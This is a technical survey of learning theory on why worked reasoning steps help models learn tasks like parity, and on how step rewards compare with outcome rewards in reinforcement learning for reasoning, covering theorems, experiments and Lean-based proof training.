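Only the second term, the signal, depends on the hidden positions. The 2ⁿ possible parity functions are orthogonal, so the signal's squared size, summed over all of them, is at most the average squared size of ∇p. For a typical hidden set, the signal's squared size is therefore at most 1/2ⁿ of that amount, or about a billionth for n = 30. Averaging over m examples leaves noise whose squared size is about 1/m of the same amount, so detecting the signal takes roughly 2ⁿ examples.

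The bound holds for any network architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network large enough to compute any parity, but at around 30 bits it still did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

The signal is much stronger if the learner knows that only a few positions count. Thirty bits have 435 possible pairs, compared with about a billion subsets. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), learning a parity of k out of n bits takes on the order of nᵏ queries about averages over the data.

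These results concern networks as people ordinarily train them and don't rule out every use of gradients. The formal proof of failure allows the gradients to contain tiny worst-case errors. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a specially designed algorithm can reconstruct the hidden positions from gradients on individual random inputs.

Gaussian elimination fails if some of the answers are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, which solves this noisy version in less than exponential time, but still takes far longer than the n³ time needed without noise.

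### What the running parities add

The last column of the table shows the running parity of the bits in the hidden positions. Whenever a bit is 1, the running parity changes if that position is in the hidden set and stays the same if it isn't. The first example therefore shows that position 1 is in the set and position 2 isn't, and the next two settle positions 3 and 4. The question 1111 alone would have settled all four positions.

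Each step depends on only two bits, the previous running parity and the current bit, so a learner can check one position at a time. With 30 bits, 10 random examples with steps are enough to find all the positions with 95% probability, compared with 35 without steps. Steps help an ordinary gradient learner far more, because it no longer has to detect a signal that shrinks with 2ⁿ.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that a network can benefit in this way. Their steps combine the hidden bits into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. If s is the sum of two bits, 2s² − 4s + 1 is 1 when the bits are equal and −1 when they differ, so every step is a simple polynomial. They showed that a wide recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, learns all the steps in a number of updates polynomial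 in n.

During training, the network continues from the correct earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing. At test time it continues from its own earlier steps, which may be wrong. Wies and colleagues bounded the error rate of the final answer by adding up the error rates of the steps. If each of 15 steps goes wrong in 0.1% of cases, the final answer is wrong in at most 1.5%.

They also trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, at the size of BERT. The models learned 32-bit parity easily when given the steps, but without them had learned nothing after two million training iterations.

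The positive result extends to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, because a worked solution can list the result of each elementary logic operation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned from answers alone by any polynomial-time algorithm. The theorem assumes very detailed solutions, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a constant number of steps would give a similar advantage. In parity, whoever writes the steps must know the hidden positions, just as whoever writes the dense reward for the lock must know the code.

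### A transformer that learns parity in one update

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a similar result for a one-layer transformer. The transformer learns which two earlier bits to combine at each step, while a fixed function converts the average of the two bits into their parity.

With bits written as ±1, the product of a step's correct result and its two source bits is 1 in every example. For any other pair, the product is +1 in some examples and −1 in others, and averages nearly zero. The gradient contains these averages, so it is noticeably larger for the right pair. If the number of examples grows slightly faster than n², a single large update from zero weights is enough for the transformer to find the right pair for every step with high probability.

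The model in the theorem is much simpler than a real transformer. Its attention depends only on positions, the designer chooses the function that computes parities, and the number of hidden positions is a power of two.

Kim and Suzuki also extended the negative result to finite data, but the gap they proved in that case is small. With more than n^{11+ε} examples and the same precision, a learner trained without intermediate steps needs more than about n^{ε/4} gradient updates. For n = 64 and ε = 1, that is about three updates, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound becomes exponential in n only if the number of examples is also exponential in n.

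The experiment showed a much larger gap than this bound guarantees. Kim and Suzuki trained four models on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with up to 32 hidden positions.

| Training | Result with 32 hidden positions |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | No progress |
| Steps, continuing from the model's own earlier steps | Some steps improved, but not the answer |
| Steps, continuing from correct earlier steps | Solved |
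| Steps, continuing from its own, with a consistency filter | Solved |

Gaussian elimination would need only about 66 of the 100,000 examples, so the answer-only model didn't fail for lack of data. The second model saw the correct result of every step during training but built on its own wrong results, so its errors accumulated. The filter in the last model sets later steps to zero until the earlier ones work, so the model learns one level of the problem at a time.

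### How many examples long solutions take

Parity has a fixed, finite number of possible rules. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) considered a more general setting, in which an unknown rule reads the text so far and adds one symbol. The same rule applies at every step, as in a language model, and the last symbol after T steps is the answer. They studied how the number of examples needed to learn grows with T if computing power is unlimited.

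If the number of possible rules is finite, the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of rules and need not grow with the number of reasoning steps. This holds whether the learner sees worked steps or only answers.

For infinite families of rules, a standard measure of complexity is the VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Joshi and colleagues proved that, ignoring the dependence on accuracy, the number of examples needed is at most proportional to D·T from answers alone and to D·log T with steps. Both bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of texts to which the rule might have been applied. With steps, the learner sees these T texts. Without steps, each binary symbol could have been 0 or 1, so the proof has to allow for about 2^T texts. For some families, the linear growth in T from answers alone is unavoidable.

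Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the remaining log T, so if D is finite, the number of examples needed to learn from worked steps doesn't depend on the solution length T. The constant in their bound also includes a second dimension, which can be as large as 2^{D+1}, so for some families the older bound is lower at any realistic length. They also proved that when learning from answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow with T at essentially any rate between constant and linear. In families where it stays constant, longer solutions don't make the steps more valuable.

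The theorem assumes that a question fully determines the steps. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) shows that if the rule is partly random, it is enough to learn single steps with an error T times smaller. The proof picks one random step from each worked solution, which turns the problem into ordinary next-step prediction.

Worked steps can save much more computation than data. Suppose each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last D bits reaches a threshold. With steps, every bit gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. Joshi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules from answers alone, under an assumption that would follow from, for example, the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption. This is a broader limit than the one for parity, which applies to ordinary gradient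 learners. With unlimited computation, D² examples are enough to learn from answers alone, however many bits are generated, and it is unknown whether steps reduce this number.

### Chain-of-thought information

The value of worked steps also depends on what they contain. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure it by how quickly examples rule out wrong rules. For two rules h₁ and h₂, they define

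$$I(h_1,h_2) = -\ln \Pr\left[\text{both rules give the same steps and the same answer}\right]$$

for a random question. The chain-of-thought information I(ε) is the smallest value of I(h\*, h), where h\* is the true rule and h is any rule that gets more than a share ε of the answers wrong.

A wrong rule h survives one example with probability e^{−I(h\*, h)}, and m examples with probability at most e^{−m·I(ε)}. Adding this up over all N possible rules, the learner avoids every bad rule with probability at least 1 − δ after

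$$m = \frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

examples. Without steps, the denominator is about ε.

For example, suppose each question is a random code for a lock with ten binary positions, and the answer is whether the code opens the lock. There are 1,024 possible codes. Any two guesses at the right code imply different answers only when the question is one of those two codes, so an answer separates them with probability 1/512. The table shows the number of examples the formula gives for 95% certainty.

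| Steps shown | Chance that an example rules out the hardest wrong code | Examples by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/512 | 5,100 |
| Whether all choices so far are right | 1/512 | 5,100 |
| Whether each choice is right | 1 | 1 |

If the steps show whether all choices so far are right, the hardest code to rule out differs from the right one only in the last position. Only examples with the first nine choices right can distinguish the two. By direct calculation, a learner needs about 1,530 examples with these steps and 3,070 without them, so the steps only halve the number needed. A learner that could choose which codes to try would need at most 11 attempts with the same feedback, because it could keep the choices it already had right.

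For parity, the measure I(ε) is ln 2 with or without steps. Any two sets of hidden positions give different answers to half of the questions, and two sets that differ in one position still give the same running parities on half of the questions. The formula therefore gives 35 examples for n = 30 in both cases. The true number with steps is 10, because most wrong sets differ from the correct one in many positions and are ruled out after far fewer examples. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound of ln(1/δ)/I(ε), which is about 4 here.

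In simulations with finite automata, where the steps list the states that the machine passes through, training on the steps gave a gain of roughly 100 to 1,000 times. Steps unrelated to the answer give no gain, but they do no harm as long as one of the learner's rules reproduces both steps and answers. Otherwise steps can hurt. If some rule gets every answer right but none ever reproduces the steps, a learner that picks the rule that most often gets both the steps and the answer right has no basis for choosing among the rules, and it would do better to ignore the steps.

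### Doing without visible steps

A model that needs steps in training may not need to write them later. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start training with complete solutions, then delete the steps in blocks of increasing size. A transformer with log₂ k layers learns parity over k hidden bits this way in log₂ k stages (five for 32 bits). It needs only a polynomial number of examples, and after training it answers without writing any steps.

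*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a related experiment with small transformers. Models trained only on final answers stayed at about 50% accuracy on inputs of 16 to 64 bits. Models that had to predict the running parities internally during training, without writing them out, solved the task in 15 of 18 runs. Models trained to write out the steps were always right on inputs of up to 256 bits, but fell to about 50% when the experimenters erased the steps.

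Answers to shorter questions can also replace the worked steps. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model first learns the parity of one bit, then of two, and so on. In each phase it can reuse an internal token trained to predict the previous parity, so it only has to combine that token with one new bit. The model is given no worked solutions, but the answers to the short questions provide the same running parities. The analysis assumes that the model learns the parity in each phase perfectly.

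Feedback at every step doesn't help if the learner can't yet work out the answer being scored. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a network had to decide whether one point in a graph is reachable from another, and each internal step let it look one link further. When the researchers scored its final answer after every step, it reached 65–70% accuracy on 12-link paths after a single step, although following the links could give only about 50% by then. It had learned statistical shortcuts, and it failed on longer paths even with more steps.

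Learning from worked steps is also harder when several people write the solutions. For the question 1011 in the four-bit example, someone who adds up the hidden positions from left to right writes 1, 1, 0, 1, while someone who starts from the right writes 1, 0, 0, 1. Both get the correct answer, but no single rule produces both sets of steps. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies when a learner can still use such a mixture efficiently. If the learner knows who wrote each solution, it can learn from each writer separately, but then it has fewer examples of each method.

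## Step rewards and outcome rewards in reinforcement learning of reasoning

In reinforcement learning of reasoning, a model writes its own solutions without worked steps to copy. After each attempt, it receives either an outcome reward based on the final answer or a step reward for each step.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made an early comparison of step and outcome feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using grade-school word problems. Training on final answers alone led to about as many wrong answers as training with feedback on steps, and it needed fewer labels. The best methods lowered the share of wrong answers from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correctly answered solutions that contained a reasoning mistake from 14.0% to 3.4%. The second improvement needed step feedback, or a reward model that imitated it.

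Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues studied harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained one reward model on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps and another on final answers. A language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on answers. The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so the gap isn't due to the labels alone, but a smaller comparison on matched data also favoured step labels.

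Uesato and colleagues trained a policy to write solutions, while Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier to judge solutions and didn't use it to improve the model that wrote them. Theoretical results that seem to disagree about the value of step feedback often differ in whether they concern training a policy or a verifier.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much more data a policy learner needs when it sees only the total reward of each episode (outcome supervision) instead of the reward of each step (process supervision). The data are K episodes of T steps, recorded in advance by a fixed policy, and each episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1. The learner also has a finite set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions that includes the true one.

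Their method converts totals into step rewards:

1. Split the episodes into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the reward function in 𝓡 whose sums over episodes come closest to the reported totals, by least squares.
3. Use this function to fill in a reward for every step of the second half.
4. Run any algorithm that learns from recorded episodes with step rewards.

The difficulty is that the fitted rewards add up correctly on episodes like the recorded ones, but the learner wants to evaluate new policies that behave differently. How well the recorded data cover a new policy π can be measured step by step. Let d(s, a) be the probability that a policy visits state s and takes action a there at a given step. The coverage coefficient is

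$$C = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)},$$

where "off" refers to the recording policy. A stricter coefficient compares the probabilities of whole episodes instead.

For example, a lock might have 20 positions, give a reward of 1/20 for each right choice, and record only the position in its state. Random play makes the right choice at any given position half the time, so C is 2 for the policy that enters the correct code. But the coefficient for whole episodes is about a million, because random play enters the whole code with probability 2⁻²⁰.

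Earlier analyses of learning from totals suggested that the larger coefficient was the relevant one. Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller one is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards misjudge the return of any policy by at most an amount of order

$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{K}}.$$

### Why errors in the step rewards cancel

The fitted step rewards can match every total and still be wrong at individual steps, because an overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another. A new policy might combine the steps in a way that makes the errors add up.

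Suppose two routes lead to the same state, and the errors so far add up to +0.3 along one and −0.3 along the other. What happens next depends only on the state, so the same continuation can follow both routes. It adds the same error to both totals, so their errors still differ by 0.6, and at least one total is off by 0.3 or more. If the recording policy visits this state often, the least-squares fit would not have produced such a reward function.

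If every episode's total reward is right, the step-reward errors up to a state s must add up to the same number c(s) on every route. The error of a single step from s to s′ is then c(s′) − c(s), which is the form of potential-based shaping. These errors cancel over a whole episode, including the episodes of a new policy that uses only steps present in the data. Outcome data can therefore leave the step rewards undetermined, but only in ways that don't change the total reward of any such episode.

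The proof extends this to small errors. States where the accumulated error varies a lot must be rare in the recorded data, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often. The proof therefore corrects for the change of policy once per state instead of multiplying a correction over all T steps.

The guarantee requires on the order of T³C·ln(|𝓡|/δ)/ε² episodes for accuracy ε. Even with step rewards, some tasks need at least C/ε², so the two kinds of supervision differ by a polynomial factor in T. That factor can still be large, since T³ is 8,000 for 20 steps. The formula, ignoring its constant, gives about 27 million episodes for the lock above when every possible code is a candidate and ε = 0.1. Flipping one choice at a time would find the code in about 20 episodes. Doubling the number of positions multiplies the 27 million by about 15, while the coefficient for whole episodes grows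 a millionfold. Jia and colleagues leave open whether the extra powers of T are necessary.

In the basic version, C is the largest coefficient over all policies the algorithm might choose. A more cautious version takes every model of the task that fits the data and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models, so the data need to cover only the optimal policy well.

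People often compare two solutions instead of scoring each one. Jia and colleagues show that the coverage result still holds in this case, but the error bound gains a factor of V·e^{2V}, where V is the largest possible total reward. The factor is about 7 for V = 1 and 110,000 for V = 5. As with a thumbs up or down on a whole episode, the cause is that when V is large, a very good solution nearly always beats both a mediocre one and a poor one, so these comparisons give little information about which of the weaker two is worse.

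### The advantage function as a step reward

Researchers also create step rewards from final answers by running a policy μ many times from a partial solution and counting how often it succeeds. The success rate after taking action a in state s estimates Q^μ(s, a), the value of that action if μ continues from there. Subtracting V^μ(s), the value of the state, gives the advantage A^μ(s, a).

Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage function of any policy is a safe step reward. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, the advantages along its episodes add up on average to

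$$J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

J(μ) does not depend on π, so the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest return. Using the advantage as the reward is also potential-based shaping, with V^μ as the potential, because the advantage is the original reward plus the expected V^μ of the next state, minus V^μ of the current one.

Using Q^μ as the step reward can change the best policy. In one example, an agent first chooses between room B and room C, then takes one of two actions there. The rewards for the two actions are 1 and 0 in room B, and 2/3 and 1/2 in room C. The policy μ goes to room B and would take the worse action in either room.

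| Choices | True return | Sum of Q^μ | Sum of A^μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, better action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, worse action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, better action | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| C, worse action | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The sum of Q^μ is highest in room C because the first Q-value already includes the 1/2 that μ would receive later, and the second Q-value counts that later reward again. In this example, μ's expected return from the start is zero, so the sums of A^μ equal the true returns.

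The learner still has to plan ahead. The advantage of the first step is 0 for B and 1/2 for C, so a learner that maximizes only the next reward goes to the wrong room.

If the estimated advantages have mean squared error ε, the loss is at most 2T√(Cε), plus any loss from imperfect optimization. Here C must hold for all policies, relative to the data on which the error is measured. With T = 20 and C = 2, keeping the loss below 0.1 requires a mean squared error of about 0.000003. If half of all attempts succeed, estimating the value of a single action that precisely takes about 80,000 completions. The bound is a worst case, and a fitted reward function can share data between states, but step rewards still take data to estimate.

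The estimates also depend on μ succeeding sometimes. In the sparse lock, the advantages of random play are a correct step reward, but random play succeeds so rarely that measuring the advantages of the first steps would take millions of attempts.

### Coverage by the base model

Training usually starts from a base model, a language model already trained on a large body of text. The base model produces the first attempts, so it determines the coverage.

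For a language model, the natural state is the whole text so far. Two different beginnings never lead to the same state, so the argument that relies on routes meeting does not apply. The step-by-step coefficient is then as large as the one for whole episodes, as Jia and colleagues point out for a common method of training on preferences.

Suppose the base model solves a question with probability q, and the target model writes only the correct solutions, in the same proportions as the base model. Each correct solution is then 1/q times as likely under the target, so the coverage coefficient is 1/q. Good coverage of a question therefore means that the base model already solves it reasonably often.

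If a solution has T steps, each step is right with probability p, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, then the probability q of a correct solution is p^T. With p = 0.9, a model solves 12% of 20-step problems but only 0.0027% of 100-step problems. The table shows the average number of attempts per correct solution.

| Chance that a step is right | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.2 | 37,600 |
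| 0.95 | 2.8 | 169 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Consider a learner that is rewarded only for its final answer and gets each step right with probability p = 0.9. If it makes 64 attempts at a question with a 20-step solution, about eight will be right on average. If the solution has 100 steps, the chance that any of the 64 attempts is right is about one in 590. When all attempts fail, they get the same reward, so the learner has no basis for preferring one over another. This calculation underestimates the success rate of models that correct their own mistakes, and it ignores answers that are right by luck.

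With a reliable check after every step, the learner could keep its correct steps and retry only the wrong ones. A 100-step solution in which each step is correct with probability p = 0.9 would then take about 111 steps on average, instead of nearly four million.

Better base models reduce this difference. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 makes the wait for a correct 100-step solution more than 200 times shorter. A learner rewarded only for final answers could also improve p on short problems before moving on to long ones, if the same skills apply. This may be why outcome rewards can work well for strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 (2025), whose developers relied mainly on them for reinforcement learning.

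The theorem on totals is of little use for judging the value of marking steps in this situation, because its step rewards are the terms of the reported total. If the only true reward is 1 for a correct answer, all earlier terms are zero, and the two kinds of data are identical. A person who marks each step as valid or invalid adds information that neither dataset contains. In the lock, for example, labels that depend only on the position and the choice reduce C from about a million to 2. The theorem also covers only recorded data, not a learner whose early successes lead it to visit better states later. Jia and colleagues leave such learners to future work.

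### Locating a faulty step

Emadi (2026) argues in *The Critical Horizon* that long reasoning falls outside the theorem on totals because its coverage coefficient grows exponentially. The paper studies how many final verdicts are needed to tell whether an early step was faulty.

Emadi compares two hypotheses that differ only at step t, such as "this step works properly" and "this step introduces an error". Later steps behave identically under both. They also blur the difference, because a solution can recover from a mistake or go wrong after a good start. The contraction coefficient η is the largest fraction of the difference that can survive one step, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions (the χ²-divergence). If the initial difference is Δ², a test with a total error of at most ε needs at least

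$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,T-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

final verdicts, as long as η^{T−t}Δ² is at most 1. With a million verdicts, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, it is impossible to test steps more than about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32.

For example, suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each step switches between the two with probability 0.05. Then η is 0.81. With n steps left, a solution that is on track is more likely to end on track than one that is off track, and the difference in probability is 0.9ⁿ. With 20 steps left, the difference is 0.12, and detecting it takes on the order of 70 attempts. With 100 steps left, it is 0.00003, and detecting it takes on the order of 1.4 billion.

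But ignoring the early mistake lowers the learner's chance of success by only 0.12 or 0.00003. The hardest mistakes to detect are those that later steps usually make irrelevant. Jia and colleagues bound how much return the learner loses, so a learner aiming to lose at most ε never has to detect a difference much smaller than ε. The two results are consistent because one concerns the data needed to find a good policy and the other the data needed to find a mistake.

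The argument changes if mistakes are permanent. A wrong first step then makes success impossible, but this is hard to detect from outcome rewards because the remaining steps are rarely all correct. If each of 100 remaining steps is correct with probability p = 0.9, a correct first step raises the chance of success by only 0.0027 percentage points. This is the exploration problem again, and the signal gets stronger as the learner improves at the later steps.

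Emadi also finds that evenly spaced checks are best if every step blurs the difference equally, which matches what Liu and colleagues found for segments of an episode. With η = 0.9, a check every ten steps reduces the factor 1/η^{T−t} for the first of 100 steps from about 37,600 to less than 3.

The result deserves some caution. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a business school, and some of its references still appear as question marks, including one for a separate paper said to prove an exponential gap by another route. The theorem lets the tester use only the final verdicts, although Emadi's definition of outcome supervision gives the learner every step of each attempt. It also requires η to be below 1, which fails if each step leads to a distinct, predictable result.

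### A ratio for training verifiers

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) claims a much smaller gap for training a verifier, which reads a solution and predicts whether the answer is right. Guo claims that training the verifier on final answers takes about T/ln T times as many examples as training it on step labels, where T is the number of steps. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

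The claim requires *chain non-redundancy*, which means that two models can reach the same answers equally often but by different intermediate steps. Most language models probably meet this condition. According to the thesis, if they didn't, step labels would add no information beyond the final answer.

The printed proof doesn't establish the T/ln T ratio. In the appendix's calculation, the number of examples a verifier needs to reach an error of ε is proportional to ln(1/ε)/ε with step labels and 1/ε with answers alone, so answers alone would need fewer examples. The appendix then gives a ratio of M/ln M, where M is the number of training examples, not the number of steps. The two error bounds in the main text don't give T/ln T either. For 10,000 examples and 20 steps, they differ by a factor of about 1.5.

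The evidence for the ratio is therefore mainly an experiment. On competition problems with an average of 14.3 steps, the formula predicts 5.4, or about 4.1 after a correction for mistakes in the step labels. The measured ratio was 4.8 ± 0.3, for verifiers with an error rate of 15%. That is close to the prediction, but a measurement at a single average length can't show how the ratio grows with T. A constant factor of five would fit equally well. (One passage in the thesis describes 6.7 as a measured value, but it is the prediction for 20 steps.)

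Guo notes that the formula, if right, is compatible with the theorem on totals. T/ln T is smaller than T, and the theorem allows for polynomial factors.

| | What the learner produces | Main condition | Extra data needed without step feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A policy, from recorded episodes | The data cover the policy's states and actions | At most a polynomial factor in T |
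| Emadi | A decision on whether one step is faulty | Later steps blur the difference | Exponential in the number of later steps |
| Guo | A verifier of solutions | Different steps can lead to the same answers | T/ln T times as much (not proved) |

### Training with a proof checker

Step labels from people are expensive and sometimes wrong. In formal mathematics, labels are cheaper because software can check every step of a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses these checks to train language models with 7 billion parameters. Lean is a proof assistant in which a proof consists of commands called tactics. It reports whether the whole proof is valid and which tactics contain errors.

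Every tactic in a valid proof receives a score of 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error receive one fixed score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it receive another. The later tactics count as errors even if Lean accepts them, because they build on an invalid beginning.

The training method, a variant of GRPO, makes a group of attempts at each theorem. The outcome part of the feedback is an attempt's verdict minus the group's average verdict, divided by the group's standard deviation. The step part is the tactic's score minus the same average. If every attempt fails, the outcome part can't distinguish them but the step part still can, so the learner gets some guidance on theorems that the base model can't yet prove.

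Kim and Yun interpret their step scores as approximating potential-based shaping, where the potential is the probability that a partial proof can still become a valid one. With exact shaping, a tactic that leaves this probability unchanged would score zero. But their scores depend only on whether Lean accepts a tactic, and Lean also accepts correct tactics that bring the proof no closer to completion. The guarantee for potential-based shaping therefore doesn't cover their scores, although the reward for a valid proof encourages finishing the proof.

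They tested two models on two benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of theorems proved with 64 attempts each.

| Model and benchmark | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP, ProofNet | 17.7 | 18.5 |

With 32 attempts, all four results improved, by 0.8 to 1.4 points. These comparisons include the effect of the outcome rewards, so they don't isolate the effect of the step scores. Kim and Yun report that training with step scores beat training with outcomes alone in most settings but not all. The gains are small. MiniF2F's test set has only 244 theorems, so the largest improvement is about six more proofs.

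Both models could already prove more than half of the MiniF2F theorems within 64 attempts. If the training theorems were similarly easy, outcome rewards alone would often have given a useful signal, leaving less for step scores to add. By the coverage argument, step scores should help more on ProofNet, where the models prove fewer than one theorem in five. The gains there were no larger, but when a model fails to prove a theorem in 64 attempts, it may also seldom get the first tactics right.
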